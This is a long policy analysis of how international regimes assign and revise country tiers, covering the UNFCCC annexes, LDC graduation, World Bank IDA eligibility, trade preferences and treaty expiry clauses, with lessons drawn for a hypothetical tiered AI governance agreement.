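An LDC loses its patent exemption when the United Nations takes it off the LDC list. The 1992 climate convention instead lists the countries with heavier duties in annexes to the treaty itself, and every unlisted country got lighter duties. Thirty-four years later, nearly all the names are still there, although the countries' economies and emissions have changed a great deal.

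### Contribution and capacity

The annexes apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). Its best-known wording is in Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 7, states have these responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledge a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

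Principle 7 thus gives two grounds for asking more of some states, that they contributed more to the harm and that they have more capacity to act. The United States accepted only the second. It declared at Rio that Principle 7 reflected the leading role of rich countries, given their wealth and expertise, and implied no legal liability.

Ukraine and Singapore show how the two grounds can conflict. On contribution, Ukraine should do more, because it has emitted more than ten times as much carbon dioxide as Singapore since industrialisation, largely from Soviet-era heavy industry, and also more per inhabitant. On capacity, Singapore should do more, because its income per person is more than ten times Ukraine's. The 1992 convention put Ukraine on the list of countries with heavier duties and left Singapore off it.

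### What each list required

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) has two lists, and a country can be on both.

| Class | Members in 1992 | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex I | the 24 OECD members, 11 countries leaving communism, and the European Economic Community | adopt policies to limit emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels |
| Annex II | the OECD members and the Community only | as in Annex I, and also provide money and technology to developing countries |
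| Unlisted | all others | only what every party owes, such as counting emissions, planning to reduce them and reporting |

Dividing countries into two lists was a sensible way to handle both grounds. Poland had burned a lot of coal, so it belonged in Annex I, but in 1992 it could hardly pay for power stations in Kenya. But negotiators had no agreed definition of a developed country and mostly used OECD membership instead. That put Turkey on both lists, although it was much poorer than most other members, and left Singapore, Qatar and South Korea off both.

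### How a country changes lists

The negotiators expected to correct the lists. Article 4.2(f), quoted in UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998), required the parties to review them by the end of 1998 and consider amendments "with the approval of the Party concerned". Any party can also propose an amendment at another time, with six months' notice. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a three-quarters majority can adopt the amendment. But because the review clause required the approval of the country concerned, the others could not use it to put Saudi Arabia on a list against its will.

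In 1997 the parties made the uncontroversial corrections to the list. UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention* records that they deleted Czechoslovakia, which no longer existed, and added its two successors along with Croatia, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Slovenia, all of which had agreed. The 1998 review considered Turkey's case but did not resolve it, and the Convention set no date for another review.

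Turkey refused to join the Convention while it was listed in both Annex I and Annex II. Pakistan and Azerbaijan had asked for Turkey's removal in 1997, and in 2001 the parties took it off Annex II but not Annex I. The decision, UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II*, invited the parties to recognise Turkey's "special circumstances" but did not specify what followed from those circumstances. Turkey joined in 2004.

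Turkey tried again in 2021 to leave Annex I, but it is still on the list. In a position paper reproduced in UNFCCC's *Proposal from Turkey to amend the list of Parties* (2021), the government pointed out that Turkey emitted 3.88 tonnes per person in 1992, compared with an Annex I average of 14.37. Four countries had joined the OECD after 1992 without entering Annex I, and half of the ten largest emitters were outside it. Turkey wanted better access to climate finance, though it said it was not seeking the funds for the poorest countries.

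Kazakhstan, by contrast, applied to join Annex I. At the 1998 conference, it and Argentina became the first unlisted countries to offer to limit their emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Conference of the Parties 4*. The parties agreed in 2001 that Kazakhstan would count as an Annex I country under the Kyoto Protocol once it ratified that treaty, but would remain unlisted under the Convention. Argentina never entered Annex I.

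Belarus was already in Annex I but had no Kyoto target. The parties approved one in 2006, but too few ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, blamed such difficulties on onerous procedures, contentious politics and worries about environmental integrity. Emissions in the former Soviet countries had collapsed along with their industry, so a generous target would have given them spare emission permits to sell without any new effort. She still thought the parties should relax the procedure to bring in countries willing to do more.

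Malta entered Annex I in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013, both at their own request. They already had to follow the European Union's climate rules, so the change added little to their burden, as had been the case when they left the Montreal Protocol's developing-country group.

Under the same approval rule, no upper-tier state in the model AI agreement could lose its place on the list without consenting.

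### Kyoto and the shift in emissions

In Berlin in 1995 the parties decided that the next round of talks would add no new commitments for unlisted countries. The US Senate objected, and in July 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Senate advised the president not to sign any treaty with new emission limits for developed countries unless developing countries also took on "specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

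The resolution was not binding and did not demand equal cuts. A promise by China to slow the growth of its emissions by a set date might have met the condition about developing countries. But the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, set no targets for China or any other unlisted country. It bound 37 developed countries and economies in transition, and the European Union, to cut emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

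Other listed countries also lost interest. Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the second-period targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended. Because the parties never agreed on a third period, the targets lapsed, while the annexes they were attached to continued by default.

Meanwhile, the Annex I countries' share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement fell from about two thirds in 1990 to about a third in 2024. The figures below are rounded from estimates by the Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists.

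| | Share of annual emissions, 1990 | 2024 | Share of all emissions up to 1990 | up to 2024 | Tonnes per person, 1990 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 23% | 13% | 31% | 24% | 20 | 14 |
| European Union (today's 27 members) | 17% | 6% | 23% | 16% | 9 | 5 |
| China | 11% | 32% | 5% | 15% | 2 | 9 |
| India | 2.5% | 8% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.7 | 2 |

These figures leave out deforestation, which would raise the shares of countries such as Brazil and Indonesia. They also assign emissions to the country where factories burn the fuel, even if the goods are exported, which raises China's share.

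Which country should do most depends on the measure of emissions used. China emits more than twice as much each year as the United States and considerably more per person than the European Union. But the United States has emitted the most over time, and China's cumulative emissions divided by its current population are about 15 per cent of the American figure. India is the third-largest annual emitter among countries, but its emissions per person are less than half the world average.

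A government can therefore choose a measure that favours it without misstating any number. But none of the measures supports treating China exactly as the Convention did in 1992. China's case is strongest on contribution, and even there its share has tripled.

### Self-chosen targets under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the annexes. Every five years, every party must submit a climate plan, called a "nationally determined contribution", with targets it chooses. Each plan is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". A country must take measures aimed at meeting its target, but missing the target is not in itself a breach.

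Governments also added the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" to CBDR. The United States and China had used this phrase in a joint announcement in November 2014. It let the United States argue that a country's position could change, while China kept the older wording. Turkey proposed that every mention of developing countries should also include parties with recognised special circumstances, which would have covered Turkey, but the other governments did not accept this.

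The Paris Agreement keeps a weaker version of the old division between developed and developing countries. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" by setting targets for absolute emission cuts across their whole economies, while the Agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. The final draft had used "shall" for developed countries. American officials objected because a binding duty might have required the Senate's consent, and the secretariat read out the change to "should" as a technical correction minutes before the Agreement was adopted.

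The Paris Agreement kept firmer language on finance. Under Article 9, developed countries "shall provide" money to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate, while other countries may contribute voluntarily. The Agreement defines neither group, so in practice governments still use the 1992 lists to decide who has to pay.

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, and by the OECD's count they reached that sum in 2022. At the 2024 conference in Baku the parties set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Western governments wanted China and the Gulf states to share the obligation, but the parties only encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily, and agreed that doing so wouldn't affect their status.

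It does, however, allow parties to count all climate finance from multilateral development banks towards the goal, including the part that China's capital in those banks supports. China announced in Baku that it had provided and mobilised more than 177 billion yuan (about $24 billion) for other developing countries since 2016. As with its later pledge at the WTO, China offered something substantive without accepting a change of category. Developing countries had sought far more than $300 billion, and India denounced the figure as soon as the chair declared the deal adopted.

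### Is a country's status fixed?

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges described common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as a way of sharing burdens fairly, taking into account states' historical and current emissions and their present capacity. The principle creates no obligations by itself, but it guides the interpretation of obligations in treaties and in customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

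They concluded that the phrase added in Paris leaves the core of the principle intact but recognises that a state's standing as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. They described a spectrum from the most developed countries to the least developed. In between are countries that have progressed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and can afford to act.

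The Court named no such country, proposed no income or emissions threshold, and did not suggest who should decide. It also left the annexes in place. It found the Convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement compatible, so Annex I countries keep their additional duties under the Convention. A rich unlisted country can no longer convincingly argue that the list determines how much it must do under the Paris Agreement, but nobody can use the opinion to move it to Annex I.

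The more immediate effect is on the targets countries choose. The judges held that every party must do its utmost and that all the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, rejecting some governments' argument that targets were entirely a matter for each country. The standard for an individual plan varies with the country's past emissions, development and circumstances, so a target that is adequate for Malawi could be inadequate for Qatar, although both are unlisted.

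The opinion gives less support to the contribution ground than developing countries might have hoped. It acknowledges the "historical responsibility of certain States", but the judges declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle, under which a polluter bears the cost of the damage, because the climate treaties don't contain it. They held that developed countries have a legally binding duty to provide finance, even though the Paris Agreement names no sum, and that the amount must be compatible with the temperature goal.

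### Antalya and the American withdrawal

The 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. The main dispute was over fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected to the final draft, which promoted carbon capture but did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). These objectors included both listed and unlisted countries under the 1992 division. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that a separate draft on cutting emissions also met opposition from both groups, from Saudi Arabia, an unlisted country, and Russia, an Annex I country.

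Governments still divide over money much as they did in 1992. Developing countries wanted a two-year programme focused on what developed countries owe under Article 9. Libnanews' *COP31* reports that they got a broader programme on climate finance that includes the subject, with reviews in November 2027 and November 2028 but no new sum. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank cited by Down To Earth, called the result largely procedural. It put new pledges to the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects such as flood defences, at about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029.

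A year earlier, in Brazil, the parties had called on rich countries to at least triple their adaptation finance by 2035, as the Sunday Times' *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (2025) reported. In Antalya they could not agree on the baseline. The minimum target would be $75 billion with a baseline of $25 billion, or $120 billion with one of $40 billion, so until the parties agree on a baseline, nobody can show that a donor has fallen short.

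The conference still produced agreement on 36 agenda items by the presidency's count, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Among other things, the Adaptation Fund will get a new 17-member board on which developing countries keep a majority. That gives them more say over how the fund spends its money, but not over how much it receives.

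The United States, the largest historical emitter, has meanwhile been leaving the system. It sent no official delegation to Brazil, and its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 Convention, which the Senate had approved without a recorded objection. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States remains a party in December 2026. Once it is out, it will have no obligations under either treaty. According to the Court, customary law separately obliges states to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, but that duty sets no emissions target and requires no payment.

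### Did the lists freeze the world of 1992?

Lavanya Rajamani, an international lawyer at Oxford, gave one of the fullest defences of differential treatment in *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law* (2006). She argued that identical duties are unfair when states differ so much in wealth and in responsibility for the damage, and that different duties can bring them closer to real equality. They also make it possible for poor countries to join. But she said differential treatment should not defeat the treaty's purpose, should follow differences relevant to the problem, and should end when those differences do.

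Critics say the annexes fail on these points. The lists exempt some of the world's richest countries from duties that bind Ukraine, and Kyoto set no limit on the fastest-growing emissions. In *The Opposite of Learning*, Depledge (2006) argued that the climate talks suffered from "ossification", meaning they had become unable to absorb new information or build trust. Depledge listed the entrenched division between north and south among the causes.

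Much of this criticism is compatible with Rajamani's defence because it concerns the lists, not the principle. A country can believe that past emitters owe more and still want South Korea to leave the group with the lightest duties. The limits Rajamani sets would require some way to move South Korea out of that group.

China, India and other members of the Like-Minded Developing Countries group want to keep the lists for a different reason. They argue that the listed countries caused the problem, are still richer and have mostly failed to cut emissions or pay as they promised, so changing the categories would reward them. This is a strong objection to letting the United States or Europe do less. It is a much weaker objection to asking Qatar or Singapore to do more, since their duties could increase without reducing anyone else's.

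The change made in Paris also gave poorer countries less to enforce. Under Kyoto, Kenya could look up Germany's legal limit and check whether Germany had met it. Now each government chooses its own target, and national commitments together remain too weak to keep warming below 1.5°C. *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* (Rajamani, 2016) described the new approach as tailored to each subject, with self-chosen targets for emissions, a clearer division between countries on finance, and flexible reporting rules for developing countries that need them. This approach reflects relevant differences between countries better than using one list for every purpose.

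In 2014, Brazil suggested a compromise called "concentric differentiation". Developed countries would be in the inner circle, with absolute, economy-wide limits on emissions. Developing countries would start further out, with targets that depended on economic growth or population, and move inwards as their capacity grew. The Paris Agreement encourages developing countries to move in the same way, but it sets no date or criterion for reaching the inner circle, so each country decides when it is ready.

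## Leaving a tier by meeting a threshold: development finance, trade preferences and the least developed country list

Lenders and importing countries rarely let a poor country choose when its special treatment ends. They set a threshold, usually an income level, and begin to withdraw the treatment once the country passes it. The World Bank, the United Nations and the main importing countries all do this, but they differ in how much discretion is involved in moving a country out of the tier after it passes the threshold.

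### The World Bank's income cutoff

The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that gives the poorest countries grants and long-term loans at little or no interest. A country qualifies if its income is low and it can't safely borrow on ordinary terms. The Bank measures income as gross national income (GNI) per person, roughly what residents earn in a year divided by the population. The cutoff for the year to June 2026 was $1,325, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

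More than half of the eligible countries are above that figure. They keep their access because the Bank doesn't consider them creditworthy enough to rely on its main lending arm, which charges closer to market rates. "Gap" countries are above the income cutoff but haven't met the credit test, while "blend" countries can borrow from both arms. Small island states can also stay eligible at much higher incomes, under an exception dating from 1985.

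Crossing IDA's cutoff starts a review, and a country keeps its access until the Bank and its donors decide to end it. India formally graduated in 2014 but received transitional IDA loans for three more years. Delays mainly hurt other poor countries, because IDA divides limited funds among its borrowers. The Center for Global Development wants firmer rules and fresh credit assessments, so that more countries leave.

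### Three criteria for the LDC list

The United Nations uses income and two indexes to decide which countries are least developed. The UN's economic and social department (UN DESA) describes both indexes in *The Least Developed Country Category* (2024). The human assets index combines six indicators of health and education, such as child mortality and literacy. The vulnerability index combines eight indicators, including remoteness, dependence on farming and the number of disaster victims.

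| | Income per person | Human assets | Vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To enter the list | $1,088 or below | 60 or below | 36 or above |
| To leave it | $1,306 or above | 66 or above | 32 or below |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | $2,684 | 77.5 | 21.9 |
| Laos, 2024 | $2,503 | 74.8 | 29.8 |
| Angola, 2024 | $2,027 | 55.2 | 38.5 |
| Benin, 2024 | $1,316 | 48.6 | 34.2 |

A country joins the least developed country list only if it meets all three criteria at one review and its government agrees. Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe have all met the criteria and declined to join. A country qualifies to leave by passing two of the three exit thresholds at two consecutive reviews, which take place every three years. It can also qualify on income alone if its income is very high.

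The exit thresholds are 20 per cent higher than the entry thresholds for income and 10 per cent higher for human assets, according to the United Nations' *Least Developed Countries Category*. Without that gap, a country near the thresholds could join and leave the list repeatedly because of small changes in its scores.

The Committee for Development Policy (CDP), a panel of independent experts, conducts the reviews. It sends its recommendations for graduation to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), and if the Council endorses one, the General Assembly takes note of it. The country then has a preparatory period of three to five years, during which it keeps all the benefits of being on the list. The committee said in *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (2025) that it would normally recommend five years, because countries had consistently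 needed that long.

The country stays on the list until the Council and the Assembly act, and the Council has left one recommendation, for the Pacific state of Tuvalu, undecided since 2012. Once the Assembly has acted, the country leaves the list on the exit date unless the Assembly changes that date.

### Tariff preferences that the importer can withdraw

Many rich countries charge developing countries lower tariffs under the Generalised System of Preferences. These schemes are optional under the Enabling Clause, so each importing country sets its own rules for removing beneficiaries.

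Under a 2012 regulation, the European Union ends trade preferences for a country that the World Bank has classed as upper-middle-income or richer for three consecutive years. The upper-middle-income class begins at $4,636 per person on 2025 incomes, according to Our World in Data. China, Thailand, Ecuador and the Maldives lost their preferences this way in January 2015. China's consent wasn't needed, unlike in the ozone and trade treaties.

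The EU also withdraws a country's preference on a single group of products when that country supplies too large a share of the EU's preferential imports of those products for three years. The limit has been 57 per cent for most goods since 2015. Under an earlier, lower limit, Indian textiles lost their preference in 2014, while Indian clothing kept it. The WTO subsidies agreement has a similar product rule.

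The American scheme began in 1976, and Congress let it lapse at the end of 2020. It excluded countries that the World Bank classed as high-income, and a country lost its preference for a product if it supplied more than half of American imports of that product or if those imports exceeded a value limit. But the president could remove a country earlier and on other grounds. In 2019 President Trump removed Turkey because it had developed enough, and India, which was poorer, because it had not given American companies adequate access to its market.

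### What happens to countries that lose the help

Countries that receive a lot of aid are often already struggling, which makes it hard to tell whether aid helps them grow. Sebastian Galiani, Stephen Knack and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *The Effect of Aid on Growth* by studying 35 countries whose incomes rose past the IDA cutoff between 1987 and 2010. A country changes little as it crosses the cutoff, except that it starts to lose aid, so the researchers could use the crossing to separate the effect of aid from the effect of whatever had led donors to give it.

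Aid as a share of national income fell by about 59 per cent on average after a country crossed the threshold. Other donors tended to cut their aid as well, rather than make up for the World Bank's cuts. Galiani and colleagues estimated that a fall in aid of one percentage point of national income reduced annual growth per person by about 0.35 percentage points, mainly by reducing investment.

Countries may often cross the threshold at the end of a boom, in which case their growth would have slowed anyway. The effect remained after the study's checks for this, but 35 countries is a small sample and the estimate covers only short-term growth. The reaction of other donors is a warning for anyone designing a tier, because many other bodies can adopt a threshold set by one. The World Bank (2025) notes, in a memorandum on that year's changes, that outside organisations use its income classes for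 operational and regulatory decisions.

In *The Perversity of Preferences*, Çağlar Özden and Eric Reinhardt (2005) found that removing trade preferences had a benefit. They compared 154 developing countries up to 2000, some still eligible for American preferences and others, such as South Korea and Singapore, that had lost them. The countries that had lost them went on to adopt more liberal trade policies.

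Özden and Reinhardt attribute this to lobbying. An exporter with duty-free access to the American market gains little if its own government offers to cut tariffs in a trade deal. Once that access ends, the exporter has a reason to support such a deal. Another possible explanation is that the United States dropped countries that were about to open up anyway. Özden and Reinhardt corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully replace choosing the countries at random. More open trade policy also does not necessarily mean higher living standards.

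*Trade Impacts of LDC Graduation* (2020), by the WTO and the Enhanced Integrated Framework, an aid programme for LDCs, is the most widely cited estimate of the losses from leaving the LDC list. It simulated what would happen if twelve countries in the process of leaving faced the next-best tariffs available to them. It forecast that Bangladesh's exports would fall by about 14 per cent and that most of the others would lose much less.

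The eight countries that left the list before November 2026 provided little direct evidence about a case like Bangladesh. Five were small island states, and another, Equatorial Guinea, mainly exports oil and gas. None had a garment industry close to the size of Bangladesh's.

### Bangladesh, Nepal and Laos

Bangladesh joined the list in 1975 and passed all three exit thresholds in 2018 and again in 2021. In November 2021 the General Assembly agreed that Bangladesh, Nepal and Laos would leave on 24 November 2026. The usual period was three years, but the Assembly added two because of the pandemic, according to the United Nations' *Graduation of Bangladesh, Lao People’s Democratic Republic and Nepal* (2021).

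In March 2025, an interim government led by Muhammad Yunus considered delaying graduation and decided against it. Its press secretary said that graduation would add to the country's dignity, according to Prothom Alo's *Graduation from LDC group in 2026 as scheduled*.

Exporters were more worried about tariffs. The Daily Star's *LDC graduation* reported that business leaders at a meeting that August asked for six more years and warned that exports could fall by up to 14 per cent, or about $7 billion a year. About 73 per cent of Bangladesh's exports benefited from LDC preferences. But Debapriya Bhattacharya, a Bangladeshi economist who sits on the CDP, said that "all the numbers are very much in favour of graduation".

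Bangladesh's new government took office on 17 February 2026 and asked the CDP for three more years the next day, according to bdnews24's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). In its letter, the government argued that a series of crises had severely disrupted the country's preparations. It cited the war in Ukraine, volatile energy prices and the political transition after the 2024 uprising, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029*.

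On 2 June the government announced that the CDP had responded positively, but the committee's assessment was less favourable than that suggests. According to *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) in The Financial Express, a Bangladeshi newspaper, the committee noted that all five earlier extensions for graduating countries had lasted three years, but thought a shorter one would serve Bangladesh better. Bangladesh had passed the thresholds comfortably, and a longer wait would delay the benefits of outgrowing its dependence on preferences. Özden and Reinhardt's findings are consistent with this.

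The committee also stretched its own grounds for an extension. Its framework doesn't recognise domestic political change as a reason, but the committee thought Bangladesh's political transition deserved consideration because domestic problems had worsened the external shocks and weakened the government's response, as Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment* reported.

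Nepal had asked for the same extension in May. It cited growth of only 2.3 per cent and conflict in West Asia, and its officials warned that losing trade preferences could affect up to 35 per cent of jobs in productive sectors, according to The Hans India's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029*. ECOSOC passed both requests to the General Assembly in July.

On 29 October the Assembly moved both exit dates to 24 November 2029, and no country objected. France, Canada and the European Union spoke in favour and urged Bangladesh to continue its reforms. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, chaired the session as that year's president of the Assembly. The CDP had recommended tying the extension to concrete reforms and time-bound plans, according to Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029*. In the resolution, the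 Assembly asks Bangladesh to report on its reforms every year, which is weaker than making the third year depend on them.

Laos left the UN list of least developed countries on 24 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries*. It was the only country to leave the list that day and the ninth to leave in 55 years. Its garment makers may face higher tariffs in the European Union, and some grants will end. The country is also heavily in debt. In 2025 interest payments took up 16 per cent of government spending, compared with 10 per cent for health and education combined.

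Bangladesh thus kept its status even though it scored better than Laos on all three criteria in 2024. The criteria measure how developed a country is but do not account for what it would lose by leaving the list. Nearly two thirds of Laos's goods exports go to its South-East Asian neighbours and their free-trade partners, where they should stay duty-free, according to CafeF's *Lào đạt thành tựu lịch sử sau 55 năm* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Bangladesh's clothing exports, by contrast, depend heavily on its LDC status.

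The EU and Britain both allow a three-year transition after graduation, so Bangladesh could graduate in 2029 and keep its current access to the European market into 2032, according to the trade press article *UN Extends Bangladesh's LDC Graduation to 2029* (Textalks, 2026). That would be fourteen years after it first met the graduation criteria.

### Avoiding the threshold, delaying the exit and sliding back

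A government has little reason to keep its people poor to stay below a threshold, since the lost income would normally be worth far more than the aid. It would lose less by adjusting its statistics. Zahid Hussain, a former World Bank economist, warned at the August meeting that Bangladesh shouldn't risk its reputation by using faulty data to argue for a delay.

Asking for more time is easier, and it's legal. Bangladeshi exporters knew what they would lose, while the benefits of graduating would be spread thinly and arrive later. The cost to foreigners was also spread thinly, among competitors in other countries and importing governments that would forgo some tariff revenue. The General Assembly therefore had little reason to insist on its deadline.

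In 2025 the Committee for Development Policy tried to make extensions harder to get. It proposed that a country should need a written request based on an external shock, a recommendation from the committee, the Council's endorsement and a decision by the Assembly. Bangladesh went through all of these steps, so procedure alone evidently doesn't stop a delay that none of the decision-makers oppose.

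Some countries no longer meet the graduation criteria by the time their exit is due. Angola qualified on income alone in 2015, thanks to oil, and then oil prices fell. The Assembly has postponed its graduation without setting a new date. In 2024 Angola's human assets and vulnerability scores were poor enough to meet the criteria for joining the list, and only its income was too high. Zambia also fell out of the graduation process, according to UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa.

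The World Bank lets countries that have graduated from IDA return. Indonesia graduated in 1980, came back after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and left again in 2008. Sri Lanka graduated in 2017, defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022 and regained access that December, although its income per person was still well above the cutoff. The Bank could readmit it because it also considers creditworthiness, which had collapsed much faster than income.

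A country that leaves the LDC list has no comparable way back. It would have to requalify under the stricter entry rules, by meeting all three criteria at once. The Committee for Development Policy has proposed a nine-year transition after graduation, during which a country that slipped below the exit thresholds could ask to return. This might also reduce requests to delay graduation, since a government could ask to return if the next few years went badly.

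### Why a closed list failed at the WTO

In 2002 India complained to the WTO about the EU's extra tariff cuts for twelve countries that were fighting the drug trade. Eleven were in Latin America, and the twelfth was Pakistan, which the EU had just added and which competed with India in textiles and clothing. The Enabling Clause requires general preferences to be "non-discriminatory", and India argued that this meant the same tariff for every developing country.

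A panel largely agreed with India in 2003. The Appellate Body rejected that reading in April 2004, in its report on *European Communities – Conditions for the Granting of Tariff Preferences to Developing Countries*, but India still won the case. The judges held that an importer may treat developing countries differently if it meets three conditions:

- The extra preference responds to a real development, financial or trade need.
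- The importer judges that need by an objective standard and not by its own assertion.
- Every developing country with the same need can get the same treatment.

The EU failed because the regulation named twelve countries without giving criteria for choosing them. It also had no procedure for adding other countries with a serious drug problem or removing those that no longer had one. Adding Pakistan had required a change in the law.

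In 2005 the EU replaced the drug scheme with GSP+, which was open to economically vulnerable countries that ratified and applied 27 conventions on subjects such as human rights, labour and the environment. One test of vulnerability was that a country supplied less than 1 per cent of the EU's preferential imports, and Pakistan exported too much to pass. After the floods of 2010, European leaders promised to help Pakistan qualify. The 2012 regulation raised the limit to 2 per cent, and Pakistan joined in 2014. Objective criteria therefore don't rule out favouritism, because whoever sets a threshold can choose it with a particular country in mind. But a change to the threshold is public and applies to every other country too.

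The ruling applies only to WTO members' tariff preferences, but it offers a useful test of whether an AI agreement's tiers are fair. If the model agreement named the United States and China as its upper tier and gave no criteria for joining or leaving, it would fail for the same reason as the EU's list. It would fail even if both countries deserved their places in the tier, because a third country with equally good safeguards couldn't join it.

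### Why income is easier to measure than trustworthiness

Income makes a good threshold partly because statisticians already measure it for other purposes. They publish it every year in dollars, using broadly common methods, so outsiders can often notice an implausible figure. Income also usually changes slowly enough for a government to anticipate crossing the threshold.

The income figures are still less precise than they look. When the UN raised its estimate of Namibia's population for 2023 by 13.8 per cent, the country's measured income per person fell by 12.9 per cent, according to the World Bank. Benin passed the LDC income threshold in 2024 by $10, so a much smaller revision could reverse that result. The UN deals with this by averaging income over three years, requiring two reviews and considering other criteria. A country that leaves the list slightly too early may lose exports and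 jobs, but importing countries can restore its trade preferences.

Trustworthiness with advanced AI has no agreed unit of measurement and no long series of past figures. Inspectors could count locked server rooms or qualified auditors, which probably matter, but the other parties mainly want to know how a government would behave if it had a dangerous system and a strong reason to misuse it. Accidents and betrayals may be rare, so ten years without one wouldn't prove much.

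A government's intentions can also change faster than its income. Bangladesh reversed its policy on graduation within a day of a change of government, while its scores stayed the same. A state that earned a licence to train advanced systems could elect new leaders the following month, so passing one inspection could not justify a permanent place in the upper tier.

Graduating from the LDC list means losing benefits, so a government that cheats has to make its country look poorer than it is. In the model AI agreement, moving up would bring a valuable right, so a cheating government would instead try to look safer than it is. It could pass an inspection at one laboratory and train a system somewhere the inspectors didn't know about. Licensing such a government by mistake could endanger every other party, and taking the licence away afterwards might not undo the harm.

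## Do temporary privileges end? A comparison of promised expiries

If no inspection can show whether a government will stay trustworthy, negotiators could instead set a date for the upper tier's privilege to end. This requires no inspection, and lower-tier states can plan around the date. But the states that hold the privilege have years to find a reason for keeping it.

### How long treaties last on paper

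The best general data come from Barbara Koremenos, an American political scientist, who drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that more than half have a limited duration. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, puts the share at over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

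She attributes limited duration to uncertainty. If a price shock or a new technology could change who gains from an agreement, governments prefer to commit for a few years and then renegotiate. She classed 60 per cent of the agreements as highly uncertain in this sense, and her tests strongly supported this link. She also argues that a short term can make a promise more believable, because a state is more likely to keep a disappointing bargain for five years than for ever.

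Her account of the 1962 coffee agreement shows how an expiry date can gradually weaken a privilege. The agreement gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. A limited term settled the dispute because everyone could accept the quotas for a few years. Exporters then redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil had to bargain each time, and although it kept the largest quota, its share fell from 39.2 per cent under the first agreement to 30.8 per cent under the last.

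These figures don't measure how often states give up a privilege on time. Koremenos's coders worked from treaty texts, which record what governments promised, not what they did when the date came. Many agreements with a limited duration are also replaced by new ones, so the arrangement can continue after the treaty ends.

A privileged state may also be able to leave before the expiry date. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that 70 per cent of the 234 agreements allow withdrawal, and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a party suspend a duty in stated circumstances. Only 13 have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit.

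### Two privileges that ended on schedule

From 1974 the Multifibre Arrangement let rich countries set quotas on textiles and clothing from particular developing countries. This was a large exception to GATT, which normally forbids both quotas and discrimination between exporters. The WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* (1994) ended the exception after ten years, on 1 January 2005. Article 9 terminated the agreement and every restriction under it on that date, and stated that "There shall be no extension of this Agreement." The WTO describes it as its only agreement that provides for its own termination.

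Importing countries did as little as they could before the deadline. Article 2 of the WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* required them to return products to normal trade rules in steps, measured by 1990 import volumes. They had to return at least 16 per cent in 1995, 17 per cent in 1998 and 18 per cent in 2002, which left up to 49 per cent for the final day. They could choose the products, and many on the list had no quota to lift. A Commonwealth guide to the agreement noted that importers had therefore lifted restrictions on only a limited number of products in the first two steps.

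The remaining quotas had to grow faster at each stage, but the formula multiplied each quota's old growth rate, so the tightest quotas loosened least. Over the decade, a quota that had grown by 6 per cent a year became about 2.3 times as large, while one that had grown by 1 per cent a year rose by only 16 per cent in total.

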